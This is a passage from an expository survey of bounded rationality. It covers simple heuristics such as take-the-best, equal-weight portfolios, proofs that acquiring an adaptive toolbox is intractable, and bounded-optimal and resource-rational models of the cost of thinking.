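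Researchers disagree about how closely people must follow a rule to count as using it. In the first of two experiments by Ben Newell and his colleagues, participants followed take-the-best's search rule in 75 per cent of cases, its stopping rule in 80 per cent and its decision rule in 89 per cent. Only a third of participants followed the rules in at least 90 per cent of cases, and Newell later called the evidence for take-the-best elusive. Gigerenzer and Brighton object that the 90 per cent standard is arbitrary and that the researchers should have tested whether another model predicted the choices better. Their objection is fair, because people make mistakes whatever procedure they use.

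Some heuristics in this family make choices that no utility function can represent. The minimalist heuristic, for example, works like take-the-best but looks up the cues in random order. Given three cities that each have one feature the others lack, it may pick the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge that it violates transitivity but point out that its inferences are still fairly accurate.

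### Why ignoring information can improve prediction

Todd and Gigerenzer report a comparison of four procedures on 20 sets of real data. Each task was to say which of two objects scored higher, for example which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The data sets had 7.7 cues on average. The researchers set up each procedure using part of a data set, then tested it on the rest. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, calculates the cue weights that best fit the known data. Tallying counts the cues for and against each object, weighting them equally.

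| Procedure | Cues looked up | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate on the data used to fit it, but it lost nine percentage points on new data, while take-the-best lost four. The differences on new data were small, but they surprised the researchers, who had expected to give up some accuracy for simplicity. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences of decision theorists to guess the result, nobody guessed that take-the-best would be the most accurate on new data.

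To explain the result, Gigerenzer and Brighton divide the error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

A procedure can give different answers when it is applied to different samples from the same source. Bias is the difference between its average answer and the truth. Variance measures how much its answers change from sample to sample. Noise is the unpredictable part of the outcome itself, which no procedure can remove.

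Suppose patients stay in hospital for 10 days on average after an operation. One forecaster always says 9 days. Another relies on a few recent cases and is equally likely to say 7 or 13. The first has a bias of 1 day and no variance, so the total error is 1 plus noise. The second has no bias but a variance of 3² = 9, so the total error is 9 plus noise. The forecaster who ignores the data does better. With thousands of cases, the second forecaster's variance would be close to zero, and the second would do better.

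Gigerenzer and Brighton demonstrate this with temperatures in London in 2000. They took random samples of 30 days and fitted curves of increasing flexibility to them. The more flexible curves fitted the samples better. But a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, was best at predicting the other days, because the more flexible curves also fitted accidental ups and downs. They also generated artificial temperatures from a polynomial of degree 3. A curve of degree 2 predicted these better than a curve of degree 10, even though only the degree 10 curve can match the underlying pattern exactly.

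Take-the-best keeps variance low by ignoring how the cues relate to one another. For example, if nearly every city with a top-league team also has an exhibition centre, the exhibition centre adds little once we know about the team, but take-the-best ignores this overlap. A more thorough version of the rule recalculates the validity of each remaining cue among the pairs that the earlier cues failed to settle. This version fits known data better, but on the city-population problem it predicted new cases less well than take-the-best, at about the level of much more complex methods.

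Those complex methods included a neural network, two procedures that compare each new case with remembered ones, and a program that builds decision trees. Chater, Oaksford and two colleagues had tested all of them against take-the-best in 2003. Take-the-best did as well or better when the methods learned from up to 40 per cent of the cities, but worse when they learned from more. However, the final test included the cities used for learning, which favours methods that fit known data closely. When Brighton repeated the comparison using only new cities, take-the-best was more accurate than all the others at every sample size.

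### Equal division and optimised portfolios

An investor dividing money among N assets could put 1/N in each. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to calculate the division that gives the best balance between average return and variance, work that later won him a Nobel prize. The calculation requires each asset's average return, its variance and its correlation with the others, which investors have to estimate from past data. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, Markowitz used equal division for his own retirement savings.

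In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) used three measures to compare dividing money equally among assets with 14 optimising models on seven sets of market data. The models included Markowitz's original method and several refinements meant to limit the effect of estimation errors. The first measure, the Sharpe ratio, is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by how much the return varies. The second, the certainty-equivalent return, is the safe return that an investor would accept in place of the portfolio. The third, turnover, is the amount of trading the strategy requires. Their 2006 draft, *1/N*, describes the test in detail.

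None of the 14 models consistently beat equal division on any of the three measures. In their summary of the results, Gigerenzer and Brighton rank equal division first out of 15 for certainty-equivalent return, second for turnover and fifth for the Sharpe ratio. The model with the best Sharpe ratios minimised variance and did not allow investors to bet against an asset. But its advantage over equal division was not statistically significant in any of the seven data sets, and it usually required more trading.

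DeMiguel and colleagues show with an example how small estimation errors cause large mistakes. Suppose two assets both return 8 per cent a year on average, are equally volatile, and have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is split equally between them. Now suppose an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent and gets everything else right. Markowitz's method makes the holdings proportional to 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 for the first asset and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91 for the second. To make them add up to 100 per cent, we divide both by 1.08 − 0.91 = 0.17. The method therefore puts 635 per cent of the investor's money in the first asset, funded by borrowing and selling an amount of the second equal to 535 per cent of that money.

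More data would make the estimates more accurate, but investors typically use only five or ten years of it. For parameters typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that Markowitz's original method needs about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. In simulations, the refined methods also needed very long records.

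These investors had too little data, whereas the cautious investor in Camara's model knew all the probabilities but could not find the best of a billion combinations. Markowitz's calculation is easy for a computer, so faster machines would not have helped these investors. A simple rule can therefore be the better choice for an agent with too little data, even if it has unlimited computing power.

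A perfect maximiser should still use all the data it has. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that it is irrational to ignore available observations, and this is correct for an agent whose probabilities properly reflect everything it knows. Such an agent could always make the choice it would have made without the extra information, so free information cannot lower its expected utility. It would also suspect that a difference of one percentage point between two nearly identical assets was an error. Markowitz's method goes wrong because it treats estimates as facts. Several of the 14 models use Bayesian statistics to correct for this, but DeMiguel and colleagues found that they had only modest success.

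The researchers say they used equal division as a benchmark and do not recommend it as a strategy. They expect optimising models to outperform it when there are few assets, a long record of data and a best portfolio with a much higher Sharpe ratio than the equal one. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) replicated the comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and reached the conclusion in the title. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, which looks for ways to beat equal division, also notes that how well methods for limiting estimation error work depends on the sample size.

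### Where simple rules lose

Similar conditions favour optimised portfolios and complex methods of inference. When data are plentiful and noise is low, variance matters less and a rule's bias matters more. Early studies found that tallying succeeded when the cues explained no more than half of the variation in the outcome, there were at most ten objects per cue, and the cues were correlated. Take-the-best is less accurate when the cues deserve similar weights, because two weaker cues together may then be better evidence than the strongest one.

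A heuristic can predict less accurately than another even where a correct utility function represents it exactly, because the agent still has to learn the order of the cues from a limited sample. Take-the-best, for example, gives the same answers as the correct weighted sum when the true weights follow a pattern like 4, 2 and 1. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested it in an artificial environment with weights of this kind and uncorrelated cues. It had no bias there, but it predicted less accurately than the version that recalculates the validity of each cue. In another artificial environment, where every cue was as closely related to the outcome as possible, take-the-best was the more accurate of the two. Variance explained nearly all of the difference in both environments.

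People seem to have some sense of where a rule applies. Someone who has heard of only one of two cities can use the recognition heuristic and infer that it is the larger. For Swiss cities this inference is right 86 per cent of the time. Recognition is almost useless for judging which city is farther from Interlaken, near the centre of Switzerland, because it gives the right answer only 51 per cent of the time. In a study by Rüdiger Pohl, 89 per cent of participants relied on recognition to judge population, but only 54 per cent relied on it to judge distance.

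### Who chooses the rule

Gigerenzer and his colleagues describe the mind as an adaptive toolbox, a collection of heuristics that evolution and learning have fitted to particular tasks. Several critics have asked how the mind knows which heuristic to use. If a heuristic works only in the right environment, much of the intelligence may lie in choosing it. In Pohl's study, for example, participants had to recognise a city and then judge whether recognition was a good guide to the answer.

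People can choose among heuristics partly because what they know often leaves them only a few they can use. Gigerenzer and Brighton imagine a visitor to Wimbledon in 2003 who wants to bet on a match between Andy Roddick and Tommy Robredo. A visitor who has heard only of Roddick can use the recognition heuristic. One who recognises both names but knows nothing else can bet on the player whose name came to mind faster. Only a visitor who remembers facts about both players can use take-the-best. Experience narrows the choice further, because people come to rely on the heuristics that have worked for them.

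Todd and Gigerenzer also accept a suggestion that the mind might choose among heuristics the way take-the-best chooses among cues, by trying them in order of past success. This would be easy, but it works only if the toolbox already contains suitable heuristics and the mind has learned to link them to the right situations.

### Why a good toolbox is hard to find

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, study how difficult it is to acquire such a toolbox. In their model, an environment consists of events, situations and actions. Each situation specifies which events are present, and the environment specifies which actions are satisfactory in each situation. A heuristic is an ordered list of instructions of the form "if this event is present (or absent), do that", with a default action at the end. The toolbox contains several heuristics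 and a selector, a list of the same form that picks a heuristic instead of an action. Such lists can express eight of the ten heuristics that Gigerenzer's group has studied most, including take-the-best. The exceptions are tallying and the fluency heuristic, which chooses the name that comes to mind faster.

The ecological rationality of a toolbox is then a fraction:

er = (situations in which the toolbox picks a satisfactory action) / (all situations).

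Adapting a toolbox means finding one whose er reaches a given threshold, within limits on the number and length of its heuristics that keep it frugal. With 40 events and 10 actions, there are about 6 × 10^86 possible toolboxes. Rich and colleagues prove that the search is hard by translating a known NP-hard problem into a toolbox problem. The number of possibilities would not prove this by itself, just as the large number of routes on a road map does not prove that finding the shortest one is hard.

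The known problem is to place at most k clinics in a district so that every village has a clinic or is next to a village that has one. In a simplified version of the translation, we create one symptom and one type of patient for each village. Each of these patients needs treatment and has the symptoms of their own village and its neighbours. One further type has no symptoms and should go home. We then look for a rule that checks at most k symptoms and is right about everyone. If five villages lie along a road and k is 2, one rule that works is to treat anyone with symptom 2, treat anyone with symptom 4, and send everyone else home.

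| Patient | Symptoms | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Village 1 | 1, 2 | Treats because of symptom 2 |
| Village 2 | 1, 2, 3 | Treats because of symptom 2 |
| Village 3 | 2, 3, 4 | Treats because of symptom 2 |
| Village 4 | 3, 4, 5 | Treats because of symptom 4 |
| Village 5 | 4, 5 | Treats because of symptom 4 |
| Healthy visitor | None | Sends home |

The rule is right about everyone because clinics in villages 2 and 4 would serve the whole road. For any map, we can use a rule that makes no mistakes and checks at most k symptoms to decide where to put k clinics. A tractable method for finding such rules would therefore also solve the clinic problem tractably, which is impossible if P ≠ NP. Applying this rule takes only two questions, but finding an easy-to-use procedure like it can still be very hard.

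This version requires success in every situation, but Rich and colleagues prove that adaptation is NP-hard for any fixed success threshold above zero. It remains hard even when the toolbox contains only one heuristic, or when each heuristic always picks the same action and only the selector responds to the situation.

Rich and colleagues show that finding a good toolbox would remain intractable even if the environments in which people evolved always allowed one. Suppose a tractable method found a good toolbox whenever one existed. We could run it on any translated puzzle for as long as it would need if a good toolbox existed, then check the result, which is easy. If the toolbox reaches the threshold, the puzzle has a solution; otherwise it has none. The method would therefore let us solve every such puzzle. A strong link between fame and winning makes "bet on the famous player" a good rule,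 but it doesn't explain how anyone came to have that rule.

The problem remains intractable even if the environment changes gradually. Suppose an agent has a good toolbox, and its environment changes by only one event, situation or action at a time. If a tractable method could always update the toolbox after such a change, we could find a good toolbox for any environment by starting with an almost empty environment and adding one item at a time, updating the toolbox at each step. This would make the original problem tractable. A small change in the environment can therefore require a complete reorganisation of the toolbox, and an agent that makes only small improvements may get stuck with a bad one.

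### Whether evolution could find one anyway

Otworowska, Sweers and colleagues, in *How did Homo Heuristicus become ecologically rational?*, estimated how long evolution would need to produce a toolbox of heuristics that acts correctly at least half the time. They considered an environment with 10 events and 50 actions, and toolboxes with three heuristics of three instructions each. There are about 2 × 10^27 such toolboxes, and the researchers calculated that a random one has about a 1.9 in a billion chance of being this accurate. With a population of 500 and a new generation every 15 years, one this accurate would appear about every 16 million years (15 / (1.9 × 10^−9 × 500)).

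That calculation treats every toolbox as a fresh random draw. Natural selection can do better by keeping partial successes and building on them, so the simulations by Otworowska and colleagues are better evidence. They started with 500 simple random toolboxes in an environment where a perfect toolbox was possible. A toolbox that was never right had a 65 per cent chance of surviving to reproduce, and one that was right half the time had an 81 per cent chance. All 20 populations died out within 1,000 generations, many within 100. On average their toolboxes were right 2.8 per cent of the time, and the best toolbox in a generation was right 10 to 40 per cent of the time. When the researchers raised the death rate slightly to strengthen selection, a fifth of the populations survived.

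Evolution had little chance of succeeding under these settings. Each survivor had 1.33 offspring on average, so if each generation replaces the last, a population of toolboxes that are never right shrinks by about 13 per cent a generation (0.65 × 1.33 = 0.87). Most populations may have died out before selection could improve them. Otworowska and colleagues also accept that learning during an individual's life might produce good toolboxes where evolution could not. The proof by Rich and colleagues is more general because it covers any process of adaptation that a computer could simulate in a reasonable time, including learning, alone or combined with evolution.

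Rich and colleagues argue that defenders of the toolbox cannot appeal to luck to explain why humans have a good one. If a coin lands tails 100 times in a row, we suspect that something about the coin makes tails likely. Similarly, we should look for something about human environments that makes good toolboxes likely. Humans would also have needed the same luck each time their environment changed.

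Another possible reply is that people plainly use heuristics successfully, so the toolbox must have evolved somehow. Rich and colleagues respond that the known successes cover a small share of what people do, and that researchers chose both the tasks and the environments. An intelligent researcher can easily find a task that suits a given heuristic, but it doesn't follow that evolution or learning tends to find such matches.

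### How good is good enough

Todd and Gigerenzer had already answered a related criticism in 2000, when some critics doubted that a simple method of selection would pick the best heuristic. They agreed that it might not, but replied that the adaptive toolbox is "not aiming at optimization". Several heuristics often do about equally well in the same situation, so an imperfect choice may do little harm. Giving up the search for the best heuristic also avoids an endless series of decisions about how to decide.

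This is a good answer to anyone who expects the toolbox to be the best possible, but Rich and colleagues do not. They leave open what counts as a satisfactory action, and their threshold can be as low as we like. They argue that some threshold is necessary because, without one, an agent that never did anything satisfactory would still count as rational.

However, a narrow miss counts as a failure in their proof. In the village example, a doctor who treats everyone without checking any symptoms is right about five of the six types of patient, and the hard part is getting the sixth right as well. More generally, an agent can reach the threshold by always taking the same action, if that action is satisfactory in enough situations. A low threshold is therefore hard to reach only in environments where no single action works that often. Even there, the proof does not establish how far below the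 threshold a tractable process would end up. If learning reliably produced toolboxes nearly as good as the best ones, that would be enough to support most of what Todd and Gigerenzer claim.

Take-the-best suggests how this might work. A learner who knows the populations of 100 cities can order ten cues by validity by going through the 4,950 pairs and counting how often each cue gives the right answer. This takes at most 49,500 comparisons. It doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the proof. The learner could instead test all 3,628,800 possible orders and keep the one that fits best, but Todd and Gigerenzer argue that the simpler ordering often predicts new cases better, for the same reason that take-the-best often beats regression.

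Rich and colleagues call the adaptive toolbox theory incomplete rather than false, and they still regard accuracy in a real environment as a reasonable standard of rationality. They accept that the hard cases may involve combinations of features that never occur in practice. If so, they say, toolbox theorists should identify those features and exclude them from the theory. They also point out that rival theories, on which people reason by Bayes' rule, are intractable in their general form too. Gigerenzer and his colleagues had counted tractability as an advantage of heuristics over these rivals. Judging by the proof, heuristics have that advantage when people use them, but theorists have yet to show that they have it when people acquire them.

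## Choosing the best procedure when thinking has a cost

Todd and Gigerenzer gave up on optimisation, but another response is to optimise the choice of procedure instead of the choice of action. An agent with limited time may be unable to find the best action, but at least one of the procedures it could run does as well as any other. An agent that uses such a procedure is rational according to several theories in computer science, economics and psychology.

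### From the best action to the best program

A computer could in principle find a perfect chess move by following every continuation to the end of the game. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that such a program might take 10^50 times too long. It would play terribly in a tournament because it would run out of time before making a move, even though it would eventually find the best one.

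One remedy is to have the program choose the calculations that lead to the best move it can find within the time limit. I. J. Good proposed maximising expected utility in this way, taking into account the utility lost by deliberating. But choosing the right calculations also takes calculation, often more than choosing the move itself. Russell and Subramanian conclude that we should look for the best program instead, because designers control the program, and the program produces both the calculations and the moves.

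Their definition starts with a machine M, a set of environments with a probability for each, and a utility function U that scores everything that happens in an environment over time. A program determines what the machine does at every moment, including doing nothing while it is still calculating. The value of program l is the average utility of the histories it produces:

V(l) = Σ p(E) × U(history that l produces on M in E), summed over the environments E.

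A bounded-optimal program is one with the highest value among all the programs M can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l), over all l in L_M,

where L_M is the set of those programs and "argmax" means the member of the set that gives the highest value.

A chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best average result against a given group of opponents under tournament rules. A bounded-optimal program therefore exists, even though no program plays perfectly within the time limit. Russell and Subramanian admit that they do not know which program it is.

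The best program can be identified for simpler machines, such as one that reads the address on each letter and drops the letter into a bin. Suppose the machine has three methods of reading addresses. The quality of a method is the average reward for acting on its answer.

| Method | Time | Quality | Quality minus 0.05 per second | Quality minus 0.09 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
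| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the best program uses the medium method, because the slow one would finish too late. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the result's value by a fixed amount, the best program uses the single method with the highest quality after subtracting this time penalty. That is the slow method when the penalty is 0.05 per second and the fast one when it is 0.09.

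If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the machine does better to run the fast method and then the medium one. It then has an answer of quality 0.3 ready between 2 and 7 seconds, and one of quality 0.5 after that. Its average quality is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30, while no single method averages more than 0.25. The best program therefore depends on when letters arrive as well as on the value of sorting them correctly.

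Russell and Subramanian describe the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent's program doesn't need to contain it. For example, the sorting machine can run one method and then another without storing how much a correctly sorted letter is worth.

Limiting rational agents to certain programs can also change how they treat each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If perfectly rational players know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is for both to betray in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the machines mostly cooperate.

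### How many samples to take

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to people. They begin by defining the best mind a given brain could have, which is the one that leads to the highest expected utility over a lifetime. To make this manageable, they divide life into episodes and define the best heuristic for a single episode:

h* = argmax ( E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)] ), over all h in H_B.

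Here H_B is the set of heuristics that brain B can carry out, and E is an average over what might happen. The result is the judgement or decision that the heuristic produces. The cost depends on how long the heuristic takes (t), the mental resources it occupies (ρ), and what those resources would be worth per unit of time if the person used them for something else (λ).

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) studies a simple case of this trade-off. Suppose a doctor's evidence gives treatment A a 0.7 chance of being right and treatment B 0.3. The doctor cannot access these probabilities directly, but can imagine how the case might turn out. Each imagined outcome is a sample from the doctor's beliefs, so it favours A with probability 0.7. The doctor imagines a fixed number of outcomes and chooses the treatment that most of them favour.

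If q is the probability that the majority favours A, the doctor is right with probability 0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q). With one sample, q is 0.7 and the accuracy is 0.58. With three samples, q is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784 and the accuracy is 0.614. Even unlimited sampling gives only 0.70, because A is the wrong treatment 30 per cent of the time. The table shows accuracy minus the total cost of sampling for two possible costs per sample, measured in the same units as a correct decision.

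| Samples | Accuracy | Net of 0.02 per sample | Net of 0.01 per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random guess) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.560 | 0.570 |
| 3 | 0.614 | 0.554 | 0.584 |
| 5 | 0.635 | 0.535 | 0.585 |
| 7 | 0.650 | 0.510 | 0.580 |

One sample is better than three at a cost of 0.02, but at 0.01 the best number is five. Sometimes it is best to guess without taking any samples. Vul and colleagues imagine someone with 100 seconds who earns a dollar for each correct answer and loses nothing for a wrong one. If answering takes a second, random guessing earns about 50 dollars. If a sample also takes a second, taking one before every answer leaves time for only 50 answers, so even perfect accuracy would earn no more.

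In the experiments Simon described, X appeared 70 per cent of the time, and people who guessed X 70 per cent of the time were right 58 per cent of the time. Vul and colleagues suggest that people often match probabilities like this because they decide on the basis of one or a few samples. Lieder and Griffiths add that people move towards always choosing the likelier option when the stakes rise, as they should if more samples become worth taking. But the explanation doesn't work for someone who already knows that X is more common, since always guessing X would take no thought.

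The best procedure also depends on which procedures we compare. A doctor who stops as soon as two samples agree makes the same decisions as one who always takes three, but needs only 2.42 samples on average. With a penalty of 0.02 per sample, stopping early scores 0.614 − 0.048, or about 0.565, which is better than taking one sample. Vul and colleagues found that flexible stopping rules like this one also use few samples when the penalty per sample is high.

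The doctor who takes one sample chooses A in 70 per cent of identical cases and B in the rest. An expected-utility maximiser who preferred A would choose it every time. As with Camara's greedy algorithm, a procedure can be a good way to pursue a utility function even though its choices do not maximise that function.

### Paying for a program

Halpern and Pass developed a more general model, in which the agent chooses a Turing machine and pays for its complexity. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, define the expected utility of machine M as

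EU(M) = Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, output of M, complexity of M),

summed over the possible states of the world s and inputs t. Complexity can mean running time, memory, the size of the machine or even how hard the machine is to think of.

In one example, an agent has to say whether a number below 2^40 is prime. A correct answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1. Using a machine that takes more than 2^20 steps, about a million, reduces the agent's utility by 10. Suppose one machine is always right but may be slow. If the agent thinks the machine has probability f of finishing within the limit, the expected utility of using it is 10 − 10 × (1 − f) = 10f. The agent should use it if f is above 0.1 and otherwise pass.

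If the agent chooses a machine after seeing the number, one of two very fast machines must be best, either the one that always prints "prime" or the one that always prints "not prime". But the agent doesn't know which. Halpern and colleagues represent this ignorance by letting the agent give some probability to impossible states of the world. For example, an agent who has not noticed that 91 = 7 × 13 may give some probability to a state in which 91 is prime.

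Including computation in the utility function also explains why people pay for information that doesn't change their beliefs about the outcomes they care about. Suppose a safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000 and has a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits doesn't make any secret number more likely than another, so the standard calculation gives the digits no value. But they reduce the number of combinations left to try from about 1.1 trillion to about a million. Halpern and colleagues can count this as a benefit because their agent's utility depends on how much computation the search takes.

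A similar cost has been used to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. An agent has to guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1, and each signal it reads is right with the same probability, above one half. If signals are right 70 per cent of the time and reading one costs 0.02, an agent that fixes the number in advance should read five. It is then right 83.7 per cent of the time, for a net score of 0.737 after subtracting the reading cost. Three signals would give 0.724 and seven would give 0.734. The agent ignores everything after the fifth signal, even if the next hundred all point to the other answer.

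This shows that ignoring later evidence can be sensible, but not that people do it for this reason. If someone keeps a first impression even when further evidence is free and easy to understand, their behavior needs another explanation. Remembering may also take resources. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) describes models in which an agent's choices include its memory and other mental resources, so it need not form the best possible beliefs from everything it has observed.

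Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, measure the cost of deliberation by how much it changes the agent's choice probabilities. If the agent would choose option x with probability Q(x) before deliberating and P(x) afterwards, the best P maximises

Σ P(x) × U(x) − (1/α) × Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The first sum is expected utility and the second is the information penalty. A larger α gives this penalty less weight. Suppose two options have utilities of 1 and 0, and the agent is initially equally likely to choose either. With natural logarithms, the best P gives the better option a probability of 0.73 if α is 1 and 0.95 if α is 3.

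This cost measures information, not computational steps. If the hospital's 2^30 generator combinations start out equally probable, becoming certain about one of them takes 30 bits of information. In the model of Ortega and colleagues, the cost grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so finding that combination by random trial would take about a billion attempts. The formula can describe how consistently an agent chooses better options, but a modest information cost does not mean that a usable procedure exists.

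### What people do when planning takes time

Psychologists have observed how people balance the quality of a plan against the time it takes to make. In one game, participants move a spider three steps across a web to collect points. Each of 16 places on the web is equally likely to hold −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. Participants can click on a place to see what it holds, but each click makes them wait three seconds. There are only eight routes but more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks, so researchers can learn much more about planning from the clicks than from the chosen route.

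The researchers calculated the clicking strategy that gives the best average score after subtracting a cost for each click. In the first experiment, participants earned 0.92 points less per round than the optimal strategy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. The optimal strategy best described 45 participants. A simpler strategy, which explores whichever route looks best so far and performs almost as well in this game, better described 41 others.

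Participants also adapted to changes in the game. When the largest gains and losses were at the far end of the web and participants could click anywhere, they tended to look there first and work backwards. When the possible gains and losses were the same everywhere, they worked forwards more often than the optimal strategy does, looking at a place after the one before it 92 per cent of the time rather than 76 per cent. This barely reduced their scores, because planning strictly forwards also works well in that version.

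Lieder and Griffiths report similar results from earlier planning research. People achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time it took, although their individual planning steps matched the optimal strategy only about 55 per cent of the time.

Calculating the best procedure can also reveal heuristics that nobody had thought of. In another experiment that Lieder and Griffiths describe, participants chose among bets and had to click to see what each bet would pay for each possible outcome. A computer search found that when the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the best procedure was to check what each bet pays for the most likely outcome and take the first bet that pays enough. This new heuristic combines Simon's idea of stopping at a good enough option with take-the-best's reliance on the most important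 cue. A follow-up experiment found that people use it for the kind of problem where it is best.

People sometimes think too much, although psychologists have often concluded that they think too little. When people earn points for correctly judging which way most of a set of moving dots are going, they tend to collect more evidence than would maximise their points per second.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) uses the same approach to compare people with AI models that reason before answering. Continuing is worthwhile as long as the expected improvement from another unit of computation exceeds its cost. The paper suggests that people and models differ in how long they treat further search as promising. A person who fails quickly may have judged that more work was unlikely to help. The paper proposes testing whether the models' extra work is useful by running the same model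 on the same problem with randomly chosen limits on its reasoning. If accuracy rises with the limit, the extra computation helps on average, even though some long attempts still fail.

### Deciding how to decide

Subtracting the cost of thinking does not make the best choice easier to find. Ortega and colleagues point out that the utility of a policy minus the cost of evaluating it is just another function to maximise. Rich and colleagues quote a similar complaint from Gigerenzer and two co-authors that optimisation "becomes more demanding mathematically with each constraint added". In the spider game, someone who could see all the points would only have to compare eight routes. Working out the best next click is much harder, because there are more than four billion possible combinations of hidden and revealed points.

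However, constraints do not always make the problem harder. The designer of the sorting machine with a fixed cost per second only has to compare three numbers. The search is easy when there are few procedures and their performance is easy to measure, but it may be hopeless when the candidates are all the programs that fit in a computer's memory. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which they expect to be easier to meet.

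A related objection is that deciding how to decide leads to an endless regress. Suppose the doctor must choose between taking one sample and three, at a cost of 0.02 each. The better choice is worth only 0.0064 more, so if working out which is better costs as much as a sample, the doctor would do better to pick either number without thinking. The doctor could first consider whether the calculation is worth doing, but that takes thought too. The economists John Conlisk and Barton Lipman wrote about this regress. Ortega and colleagues conclude from it that an agent can never take full account of the cost of its own reasoning.

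The doctor can avoid the regress if someone else chooses the procedure. A hospital that writes a guideline for many such decisions gains 0.0064 each time a doctor takes one sample instead of three. If working out the guideline costs 1, the total gain exceeds that cost after 157 decisions. The doctors then follow the guideline without calculating what their thinking costs. Lieder and Griffiths similarly say that their formula describes a problem for evolution, development and lifelong learning to solve, and that people rarely have to solve it themselves.

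The hospital still has to decide how much effort to put into the guideline, and it cannot calculate that perfectly either. Because of this regress, an agent cannot justify every step of its deliberation by a further calculation, but its procedure may still be good. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine does better, even if its designer found it by luck or stopped searching for no good reason.

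Ortega and colleagues propose an alternative in which the agent tries to find the best policy, improving its answer until it is interrupted and has to act. To an observer, the agent may appear to have balanced utility against the effort of deliberation, although it never considered that effort. The formula describes the agent's behaviour, not its calculations, as with Friedman's billiard player.

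Agents that do manage their own thinking can use a shortcut. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson proposed that people choose each mental step by comparing its cost with the immediate improvement they expect, without planning further steps. Lieder and Griffiths report that this model predicted how people search for information in some experiments. But the shortcut can make an agent stop too early. In the doctor's case, a second sample never helps by itself, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie. A doctor who breaks ties at random is right 58 per cent of the time with either one sample or two. A doctor who looks only one step ahead would therefore stop after one sample, even if samples cost almost nothing and a third would be well worth taking.

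### Whether costs can explain anything

The triviality objection applies to costs as well as utilities, because suitable costs can make almost any behaviour look optimal. For example, if an adviser always names the first application in the pile, we could say that the cost of reading the second would have outweighed the benefit.

The risk is greater when researchers estimate costs from the same behaviour they want to explain. Felso, in a dissertation on individual differences in planning, fits each person's planning costs with several parameters, including a cost for looking further into the future. Planning that seems poor may then be the best available to someone with those costs. Felso reports that the model explains people's planning better than simpler models do. But a good fit does not show that looking ahead is more costly for some people, who might instead have learned a bad habit.

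Researchers can test such an explanation by keeping the costs fixed and changing something else, such as the value of a correct decision. Suppose the doctor takes one sample when a correct decision is worth 1. If the doctor is choosing the best fixed number of samples, each must cost at least 0.0168, or three would be better, and at most 0.08, or guessing would be better. If a correct decision is then worth 5, a sample costs at most 0.016 of that value, which is below 0.0168, so the doctor should take at least three. A doctor who still takes only one is not following the model, for any cost in the original range. One could defend the model by claiming that the cost of thinking rose with the value of a correct decision, but that claim would need separate evidence.

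The spider game is a test of this kind, because the researchers changed where the large gains and losses were likely to be and participants changed how they planned. The researchers also set a three-second delay for every click, although they still had to estimate how much each participant minded waiting. Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality mainly as a method for turning assumptions about goals and mental limits into predictions, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. If a prediction fails, researchers revise the assumptions and test again, which is reasonable as long as the revised model also has to predict new behaviour.

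### How an agent could acquire the procedure

If people rarely work out the best procedure for themselves, something else has to supply it. Rich and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper that finding a good procedure is hard in this case too. Their model is like the one in their toolbox proof, except that each action gets a score from 0 to 1 instead of counting as satisfactory or not. The task is to find a procedure for choosing actions with an average score that reaches a given threshold and a cost within a given limit.

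Finding a good enough procedure for a given environment is NP-hard for resource-rational procedures, as it is for adaptive toolboxes and for minds made up of specialised modules that each ignore most of the available information. The proof translates another NP-hard problem into this one. In that problem, we are given a list of three-person teams and must decide whether we can choose some of them so that everyone belongs to exactly one chosen team. If P ≠ NP, no tractable process can find a good enough procedure in every environment that allows one.

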